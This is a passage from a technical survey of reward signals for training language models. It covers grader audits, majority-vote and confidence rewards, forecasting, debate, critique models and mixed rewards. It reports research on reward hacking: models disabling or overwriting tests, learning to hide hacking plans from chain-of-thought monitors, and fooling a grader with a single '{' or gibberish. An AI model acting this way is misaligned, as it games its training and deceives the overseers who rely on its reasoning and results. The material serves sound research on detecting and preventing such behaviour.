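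Averages can hide damage even when the scores are accurate. In one study of models trained on their own majority answers, the models stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on problems it already solved some of the time. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to cite nearly every feature had the highest combined score, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. Developers should compare results problem by problem and look at each part of a combined score.

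A control run with random rewards shows how much of a gain came from the feedback. In the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only 7.7 points of the MATH-500 gain can be credited to the correctness of the rewards. The control requires another training run. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a control that rewards only the answer's format.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of hacking. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and asking them follow-up questions made monitoring easier still.

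The reasoning is part of the training record, so the proof about identical records also applies to it. Reading the reasoning helps because the monitor has knowledge of the task. For example, a plan to disable the tests is evidence of hacking only when combined with the knowledge that the designers wanted the tests left alone.

A model can also hack its reward without mentioning it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tried to prevent this by first training models to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt had influenced their answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers suggested by other cues. Afterwards, 6% of responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88% without the earlier training. The models acknowledged the cues' influence 94% of the time, up from 42% before reinforcement learning. The method makes hacking easier to detect, but the flawed reward still has to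 be fixed.

Penalising a model for stating plans to hack the reward can teach it to hide those plans and keep hacking. Suppose two rollouts both disable the tests and pass, but only one states the plan in its reasoning. A penalty for the stated plan gives the other rollout a higher advantage, so training reinforces hacking without stating the plan. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) reports this effect in an OpenAI reasoning model.

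According to OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning in a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, during reinforcement learning (RL). It nevertheless discovered that graders had accidentally scored this reasoning during the training of some released models. It fixed the affected reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. An outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

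Other OpenAI results are also fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argues that this limitation makes oversight more reliable. The monitorability study found that reinforcement learning at the frontier scales of the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI has since released many of its tests and added results to the system cards of models from o3 to GPT-5.4 thinking. Those models all predate GPT-6 Astra, so their results can't establish how well monitoring works on it or its successors.

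### Repairing the signal

Once an audit finds a fault, fixing the grader is usually better than correcting for the fault during training. Faults tend to be concentrated in a few tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite, although errors in the larger suite caused some of those failures. Repairs make the reward more accurate but don't necessarily make the model more capable. In the same study, replacing all the original tests barely improved performance on new tasks.

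The effort required varies widely. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated procedure, which ran candidate tests in isolated containers, repaired 9 of 11 hackable code tasks for $3.60 in total. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent about 50 minutes of engineers' time on each task they repaired or retired.

Restricting what an agent can reach also helps. According to Gupta and Joshi, hardening the environments in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. The test used existing models, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained in the hardened environments would find new exploits.

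If the grader can't be repaired, a trusted checker can replace it on some training steps, though Egashira and colleagues had to do this on every second step to prevent collapse. The replacement helped because once the flawed grader accepted everything, it gave all rollouts the same reward, so the policy learned only from the trusted checker.

Developers can also act on signs of hacking in the model's internal activity. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with Phi-4-mini in which researchers identified a pattern of activity associated with shortcuts and reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed it. The hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The model still hacked in about a quarter of rollouts, so this method is a poor substitute for tests that the model can't overwrite.

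### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train on automatic rewards. The list below adapts it and adds the searches, repairs and treatment of reasoning discussed above:

- The grader's name, version and settings, and the same details for the grader used in the final evaluation.
- False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with sample sizes and the source of the true labels.
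- The methods used to search for wrong outputs that pass, and what they found.
- A trusted score beside the training reward, for both the final and the best checkpoint, with the number of runs.
- Results by problem and category, including success within several attempts as well as one.
- Control runs with random and format-only rewards, more than one model family, and test problems published after the training data was collected.
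- Whether any grader could see or score the model's reasoning.
- Changes to tests or environments during the run, and how often a trusted checker replaced the usual one.

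## Training where no ground truth is available

An audit needs a source that is more trusted than the grader. For some tasks, the developer has no such source or can rarely afford to consult it. This can happen for four reasons, and each leaves a different signal to train on:

| Situation | Example | Signal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The truth exists but is late or costly | A forecast, a laboratory result | Outcomes of past cases, and a few new results |
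| The truth exists, but no available judge can recognise it | A long research argument | Checks on parts of it, the verdicts of judges who have help, and agreement among the model's own answers |
| People dispute the standard | An ethical question | The judgements of a chosen group, and checks on facts that all sides accept |
| The standard is the audience's taste | A joke | The audience's own choices |

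If a developer wants jokes that a certain audience finds funny, that audience's choices are the ground truth. A reward model trained on those choices can still misjudge unfamiliar kinds of joke, and the developer has to decide whether making people laugh today matters more than telling jokes they still find funny in a month. But the developer can settle most doubts by asking the same audience again.

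Asking more people doesn't settle a dispute about values. Suppose 60% of reviewers think a doctor may break a patient's confidence in a certain case, and 40% disagree. A larger sample would only measure that split more precisely. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits the split with a score gap of 0.41. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. The developer can still reward accurate facts and ask supporters of each view whether an answer states their view fairly, but has to choose whose judgement counts for the verdict.

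### Forecasts as a source of reward

Nobody can grade a forecast when a model makes it, but a developer can train the model on past questions whose outcomes are known. The outcomes must be more recent than the model's training data, and the developer must give the model only news published before the forecast date. Otherwise the training data or the news could contain the answer.

The usual reward comes from the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability, f, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

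reward = 1 − (f − o)²

Stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward, but single outcomes are noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one rollout states 0.7 while another states 0.9:

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 70% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| It doesn't | 30% | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The overconfident forecast scores higher 70% of the time but loses by more when it is wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference in margin. In a group of these two rollouts, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, so the overconfident forecast has an average advantage of +0.4 and training favours it.

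*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel et al., 2025) adapts GRPO to forecasting and removes this division. Its best results came from training with another algorithm, ReMax, on about 110,000 mostly synthetic questions. When seven of its predictions were combined, the 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) generates training questions from daily news. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger proprietary models at predicting events from May to August 2025.

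This approach needs many events that resolve soon. A question about 2040 gives no reward in time to be useful, and skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-range ones. Laboratory results are harder to use because each new one costs money, so a developer has to choose a few to pay for.

### Votes and confidence as rewards

A developer without outcomes or labels can reward a model for giving the answer it gives most often. In majority voting, the software samples many answers to a question, takes the most common one as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train models on a benchmark's questions without the correct answers. It sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them.

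A confidence reward uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. One version rewards a high probability for the whole output. Another rewards low average entropy, which means that, on average, the model concentrated its probability on few candidates for each token. Unlike rewards based on the probability of a reference answer, these use no outside text.

Both kinds of reward assume that the answer a model favours is usually right. Suppose that in a group of 20 rollouts on one question, six give the right answer, nine give the same wrong answer, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, so those nine rollouts each get an advantage of +1.11, while the six right ones each get −0.90. J is −0.64 on this question, so training makes the model worse at it.

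He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive where repeated votes lead. If p is the winning answer's current share and β is the strength of a KL penalty measured from the current policy, the optimal share after one vote is

p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the example develops as follows:

| Votes so far | Right answer | Shared wrong answer | Other answers |
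|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| 2 | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 94% | 3% |

Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the winner of the vote never changes, the policy converges on the answer that won at the start. They call this sharpening. It can also help. If the wrong answers had all been different from one another, the right answer would have won with 30% of the vote, and training would have moved its share towards 100%.

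Researchers trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

### Large gains on small sets of questions

Training with majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9 to 40.2. But it lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1 to 27.7, and a Mistral model solved no AIME problems after training with it. On MATH-500, a smaller Qwen model improved more on the easiest problems, from 25.9% to 71.2%, than on the hardest, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

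Zuo and colleagues attribute the AIME gain partly to accurate rewards. At the start, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the label and so correctly received a reward of 0. The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. If 4% of the answers to a question are right and 16% give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote, then 80% of the rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the wrong answer.

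The gains must therefore come from questions where the vote is right, or from changes that help on every question. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the test by difficulty, the model's answers to the easiest problems shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072, so the untrained model may have reached it before finishing many of these answers. He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the votes were wrong, and its scores on two competitions still improved.

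In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) measured such general effects with a control that rewarded only the answer's format. Their main model wrote its own questions, answered them and learned from the majority vote. Its accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 94.8%, compared with 82.6% for the control. On linear equations, its accuracy rose from 44.0% to 60.0%, but the control reached 55.3%, which is about 70% of the same gain.

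Gupta and Joshi add that Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training data may have included the 2024 AIME. That can't explain why a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 51.7 to 69.2, but this model is also newer than the test and may have been trained on it too.

### Collapse on larger sets

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with majority voting. At first the model matched a copy trained with the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. They also describe another study in which the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

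Tuning only postponed the collapse, which came after about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found. The size of the training set mattered more. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The 32-problem run also moved the policy only about half as far from its starting point as the 512-problem run. He and colleagues hypothesise that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

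Confidence rewards can fail in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output favours short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy favours repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with near certainty.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. When the researchers removed the questions with wrong majority labels from training, performance stayed stable. With those questions included, labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped, which suggests that each round of wrong labels led to more.

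Training can also do damage without a visible collapse. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training failed to recover some solutions that the model's first vote had found. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window* (2026), the study in which models stopped solving 21.6% of problems, also tested safeguards. The safeguards raised its strongest model's average score from 57.6 to 59.7.

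Without true labels, a developer can't tell from the reward when to stop training. He et al. use the time a model takes to collapse to judge whether it is worth training. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. It requires the true answers because collapse is defined as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, although He et al. describe the test as needing no labels.

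### How much a little outside checking restores

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) selects a candidate answer by vote but rewards it only if software can prove it in Lean. This takes one proof attempt per group instead of one per distinct answer. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers, according to Gupta and Joshi. Two other models also matched training on the true answers.

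When the proof attempt fails, the method penalises the winning answer and rewards the others according to how many rollouts support them. In the group with nine shared wrong answers, six right ones and five scattered ones, and with the penalty's weight set to 1, the rewards are:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer | −0.25 |
| Right answer | +0.30 |
| Scattered wrong answers | +0.08 |

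Training can reward answers that software proves after translating the question into a formal statement. This favours the right answer even though nobody has identified it. But the software may mistranslate the question or fail to find a proof, and the method then penalises a right answer. It also can't help with questions that have no formal statement.

Wang and colleagues instead obtain true answers for 20% of the questions. They value each label by the distance between the group's advantages computed with the true answer and those computed with the vote. For the group with six right answers, the distance is 8.0. If the same group had contained no right answers, it would be 4.5. A label is therefore worth more when the model already produces some right answers that the vote would penalise.

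Computing this distance requires the label, so the method predicts it from features of the rollouts, such as their length and how the answers are distributed. It also discards questions that look unreliable but not valuable enough to label. With a 20% labelling budget, the method substantially narrowed the gap to full supervision. When the researchers chose the labelled questions at random, training still collapsed.

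A weak checker can help too. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers that pass a check with an outside tool get more weight in the vote. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's AIME score to 20.8, from 15.8 with plain voting. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool accepted were right, yet the weighted vote did better on all 15 pairs of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse.

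Suppose the tool accepts five of the six right answers, three of the nine shared wrong ones and all five scattered wrong ones. Each accepted answer counts as five votes and each rejected answer as one. Only 38% of accepted answers are right, but the right answer beats the shared wrong one by 26 votes to 21, because the scattered wrong answers all differ and their votes don't combine.

Other methods stabilise training without any outside signal. They delay collapse, but they can't correct a model whose most common answer is consistently wrong.

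### Debate

Outside checks of this kind need answers that a program can verify or a developer can buy. A person usually has to check a long research argument. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that evaluators may need help from models once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. Training rewards the winner, which encourages each model to expose the other's errors. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check ten. A judge who picks steps at random finds the error 5% of the time, but if the opponent points out the faulty step, the judge has to check only that step.

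Early tests of debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. However, the debaters' advantage over the judges was access to the story, which is easier to overcome than superior ability because the debaters could quote the text.

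Later work tested harder conditions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and found that debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with advice from a single model. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points (in chess, the stronger player would score about 91%), oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding backdoors planted in code.

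Debate also has a known theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible parts so that neither side can locate the error, even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a protocol in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in the estimated probabilities of the parts don't affect the judgement too much.

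### Critique models

A critique model lists the flaws in an output for a judge to check. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

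In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to find problems in proofs written in ordinary mathematical language and to predict the grades that experts gave them. Because the verifier could invent flaws, a second model checked during training whether the reported problems were real. The verifier supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. With a large amount of computation at test time, that model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

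This is among the strongest results for critique as a training signal, but mathematics is especially well suited to critique. Experts agree on what a valid proof is, and a reported gap is either there or not. A second model could confirm fewer of a critic's objections to a historical or strategic argument.

### From easy problems to hard ones

If people can grade only easy problems, a developer can train on those and hope that what the model learns carries over to harder ones. Either the policy or its grader can do this generalizing. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on the easier levels of MATH and used them to improve performance on the harder ones. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. The resulting model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language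 tasks, but the method worked much less well for predicting which chat answers people preferred.

As proofs became harder to grade, *DeepSeekMath-V2* ran its verifier many times on each one and accepted a reported flaw only when repeated checks confirmed it. These automatic grades entirely replaced human grades in the last two rounds of training, and they agreed well with experts' grades in spot checks.

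A grader that works on easy problems can fail on hard ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0% in the hardest quarter. A policy trained on its verdicts would lose much of the training signal on the hardest problems, where that signal matters most.

These experiments also share a limit that better methods can't remove, because researchers can measure success only on hard problems that have known answers or that experts can grade. A result in competition mathematics therefore shows that training can carry over to problems too hard for the grader used in training, but not that it can carry over to problems that no one can solve or grade.

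### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for debate, critique and human oversight in general depends largely on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it. If so, a judge can supervise a policy somewhat more capable than the judge. The argument assumes that a reliable check exists and takes little effort, that the judge carries it out instead of reacting to how the output looks, and that the check keeps working as training optimises the policy against the judge.

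All three hold best for formal proofs and many puzzles. The Lean kernel can check a proof in seconds, even if finding it took years. He et al. tested a less exact check, in which Qwen3 models judged their own answers and those verdicts served as the reward. The task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy exploited the judge, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just above 60% to more than 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, so even an easy check depends on a judge that can follow instructions.

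The first premise, that finding a flaw is easier than finding a solution, is weaker for some tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that checking a sum takes nearly as much work as computing it, so they used majority voting for arithmetic and tests for programs. In a research argument, the flaw may be a missing control or an assumption that fails in one case. Noticing that a control is missing can require the same knowledge as designing the study.

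Persuasive outputs put the second premise in doubt. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion isn't deception, and a donation request has no right answer, but a policy with this skill could win a judge's approval without improving its work. This happened on a smaller scale when preference training made human evaluators accept more wrong answers. An equally skilled opponent may offset the effect, since Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive.

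The third premise does not hold in at least some cases. One verifier mentioned earlier missed far more wrong answers from a strong model than from a weak one, although nobody had trained either model against it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. A reward for code that runs and experiments that finish would have measured the engineering but not what the authors objected to.

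The authors could recognise the problem, but they had already spent months or more on the same questions. That made them unusually well prepared to judge the answers, and perhaps also unusually attached to their own. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail in this way, but they do show how much expert work a trustworthy verdict can take. A training run with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 research questions would need 16,000 such reviews.

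## Choosing and combining signals for a task

Most tasks are easier to grade than open-ended research and have some parts that a program can check. Developers therefore combine signals, either by training on them one after another or by adding several into a single reward.

### Signals in sequence

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Llama 3.1 models in three stages, each on a different kind of data. They fine-tuned on supplied answers to teach a broad set of skills. They then used DPO on pairs that compared the model's own answers with those of other models. RLVR came last, for skills with checkable answers, such as mathematics and following precise instructions. The 405-billion-parameter model scored as follows after each stage:

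| Benchmark | Supplied answers | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO improved chat the most but lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 points. Training with the exact checker more than recovered that loss without undoing the gain in chat.

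DeepSeek put the checker first. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company began with R1-Zero, which it trained only on exact checks of answers and programs, plus an equally weighted reward for the right format. It skipped human demonstrations because they might limit the strategies the model explored. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning, since it had seen policies hack them in long runs and retraining them takes a lot of computation. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it mixed languages in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. R1 itself went through four stages to fix this:

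| Stage | Signal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likelihood, on thousands of conversational examples | Readable reasoning |
| 2 | Exact checkers, plus the share of words in the right language | Reasoning ability |
| 3 | Likelihood, on the model's own selected outputs and other text | Writing and general skills |
| 4 | Exact checkers for reasoning prompts, reward models for the rest | Helpfulness and safety |

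The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. DeepSeek applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of Stage 4's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, adds that preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

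Developers haven't settled on one order for these signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists models from 2025 that followed a recipe similar to R1's (Qwen 3), used only reinforcement learning (Magistral) or used only fine-tuning on supplied text (K2-V2). *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, starts with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen the rubric, and then uses reinforcement learning with rubric rewards. The first stage doesn't use the judge, so the judge runs fewer times.

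### Choosing a signal for open-ended chat

Exact checkers can't grade most chat, and the skills they train don't necessarily carry over to it. Bhaskar and colleagues compared four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which other developers had trained mainly on mathematics, with models they trained themselves using a reward model. On four chat and writing benchmarks, the mathematics models averaged between 8.2 and 37.4 and the reward-model group averaged between 42.4 and 54.1, although the two groups differ in other ways too.

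Their method has the policy reason at length before it answers, as in RLVR, but a learned reward model scores the answer. For comparison, they trained a matching model for each run with the same reward but no reasoning. Reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by 3.3 to 8.2 points across four starting models. The best result came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached 44.0 with reasoning and 35.8 without. Model judges grade these benchmarks, but a human evaluation also favoured a model trained to reason. However, scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, were lower with reasoning in three of the four comparisons.

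The choice of reward model mattered more than whether the policy reasoned. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, Llama-3.1-8B had a chat average of 14.8, compared with 35.4 with the standard reward model.

### A rule first, then a model

When reference answers are available, a hybrid grader applies a rule first and uses a model to recheck only the answers the rule rejects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The rule alone raised the average benchmark score from 41.0 to 55.0. The hybrid raised it to 57.3 but took 25.7% more training time. Training longer with the rule alone didn't close the gap. *TinyV* (2025) also reports better final performance and faster convergence with a small rechecking model. Gupta and Joshi put its gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each step taking 6% longer.

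Applying the rule first saves computation but doesn't protect against the rechecking model's false positives, because nearly every wrong answer fails the rule and is then passed to the model. When the researchers fine-tuned that model to grade more accurately, the policy learned to fool it with a single "{" or a string of gibberish. The training reward jumped after about 450 steps while true performance fell, and even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6. xVerify, a different model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of being hacked in the same set-up, so *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends graders of that kind.

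The second grader should recheck the kind of verdict that the first tends to get wrong. Answer rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so the second grader should recheck their rejections. Test suites often accept wrong programs, so it should recheck their acceptances. Accepting nearly every correct program isn't enough to make a model suitable for rechecking acceptances. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), model graders for code could recognise most correct programs and still provide poor training rewards, though each grader had only one run.

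### Two signals in one reward

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a rule and a reward model so that an answer the rule accepts always outranks one it rejects. They rescale the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, separately for accepted and rejected rollouts. If s is the rescaled score and w is a small number such as 0.05, then

rejected: reward = −w + 2ws

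accepted: reward = 1 − w + 2ws

Rejected rollouts score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The rule determines each rollout's group, and the reward model ranks the rollouts within each group.

On 750 answers that were hard to check, one rule accepted 68.4% of right answers and no wrong ones, for a J of 0.68. The reward model could accept 91.7% of right answers, but only by also accepting 46.4% of wrong ones, and no threshold tested gave it a J above 0.51. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each signal, after fine-tuning that brought it to 48.2 on easily checked tests and 47.1 on the others:

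| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model | Rule | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

The combined reward did best throughout, but the choice of training problems mattered at least as much. Even on hard-to-check tests, models trained with the combined reward scored almost 10 points higher when their training problems were easy to check. A developer with both kinds of problem may gain more by selecting the checkable ones than by building a better grader for the rest.

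The small w gives less protection than it seems to. If the rule rejects all eight rollouts and their rewards are evenly spaced from −0.05 to 0.05, standard GRPO divides by a standard deviation of about 0.033. The top rollout then gets an advantage of +1.53, close to the +1.73 that a right answer gets when two of eight are right. In such groups, the reward model alone determines what the policy learns. This probably helped here, since Tao and colleagues found that grading the rejected rollouts more finely mattered more than grading the accepted ones. But it also lets the policy exploit the reward model on the problems it can't solve.

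### What goes wrong in a mixture

When a developer adds two scores, the one that varies more within a group of rollouts has more influence on the ranking. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, while a reward model's scores for the same rollouts differ by as much as 3. A wrong answer that the reward model scores 2 points above a right one then gets a higher total. Changing the weights helps only until the spread of scores changes.

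A minor component can also determine the advantages when an easy one saturates. If all eight rollouts are right and half also earn a formatting bonus of 0.05, the advantages are +1 with the bonus and −1 without it, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. Dropping groups whose rollouts all score the same on the main component prevents this, as does not dividing by the standard deviation.

The policy may also raise its score on a weak grader while lowering its score on a strong one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus half of a style score between 0 and 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while the average style score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the average total reward rises from 1.0 to 1.1. Only separate curves for the two components would show that the model has become worse at the task.

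Plotting each component of a combined signal separately can't reveal a decline in an ability that no component measures. When Bhaskar and colleagues switched to a newer and generally stronger reward model, the chat average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 35.4 to 39.0, but its MMLU-Redux score ended at 47.7, down from 61.1 before reinforcement learning. They conclude that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat, which is consistent with their other two tests of knowledge and instruction following but not with the MMLU-Redux result.

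Assigning each prompt to one main grader avoids some of these conflicts. GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so it never compares a checker's mathematics scores with a reward model's chat scores. Bhaskar and colleagues trained on equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts and improved both abilities. Both kinds of prompt still update the same parameters, so a developer has to keep testing each ability.

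### A sorting library

Suppose a developer wants a policy to write a sorting library that is correct, stable, fast and readable. (A stable sort keeps items with equal keys in their original order.) An exact checker can test correctness and stability. It should confirm that the output is in order, that it contains exactly the input's items, and that items with equal keys haven't swapped places. If it didn't check that the items match, a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

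These checks need no stored answers, so the developer can generate new inputs at every step, which makes a table of memorised results useless. The inputs still have to be varied. A list of 100 random 64-bit integers almost never contains a tie, so such lists would rarely expose an unstable sort. The inputs should include lists with many ties, lists already in order and empty lists.

A capable model will soon pass nearly every test, and the pass/fail signal will then give it almost no information to learn from. The developer can add a reward for speed that only correct programs can earn. The policy is likely to exploit this reward by adding special cases for the benchmark's inputs, interfering with the clock or benefiting from lucky timings. Counting comparisons instead of seconds removes the timing noise, though it ignores the time spent moving data in memory. Fine-tuning on well-written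 code beforehand is a safer way to improve readability than rewarding a style score, because it gives the policy no grader to exploit.

The audit needs a second input generator and a second machine that training never uses. The developer should also have another model try to write incorrect programs that pass the tests, and read a sample of the fastest accepted programs. Training should stop when further speed gains no longer appear on the second machine with inputs from the second generator.

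### A summary of medical evidence

A summary of clinical trials has several parts, and no one signal covers them all:

| Part | Signal | Likely exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Figures match the trial reports | Exact checker | Including only figures that are easy to match |
| Each claim follows from its source | Model judge that sees the cited passage | Claims too vague to contradict |
| Important results and harms appear | Rubric written from the trial reports | Longer summaries with more claims |
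| Certainty matches the evidence | Reward model fitted to clinicians' comparisons | Hedging every sentence |

A wrong dose or risk can make a summary dangerous, so the final standard should be that every figure is right. Rewarding only summaries that meet this standard gives too sparse a signal early in training. If a summary needs 20 figures and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, only about 1% of summaries pass. The developer can first reward the share of required figures that are right, and later reward only summaries that get them all right. The list of required figures has to be fixed in advance, or the policy can raise its share by adding easy ones.

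The judge needs particular care. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges in which balanced accuracy on the harder half of disputed rubric items ranged from 56% to 85%. Guessing would give 50%. The rubric should also penalise unsupported claims, since rubrics that mostly rewarded content led earlier medical models to write longer and less accurate answers.

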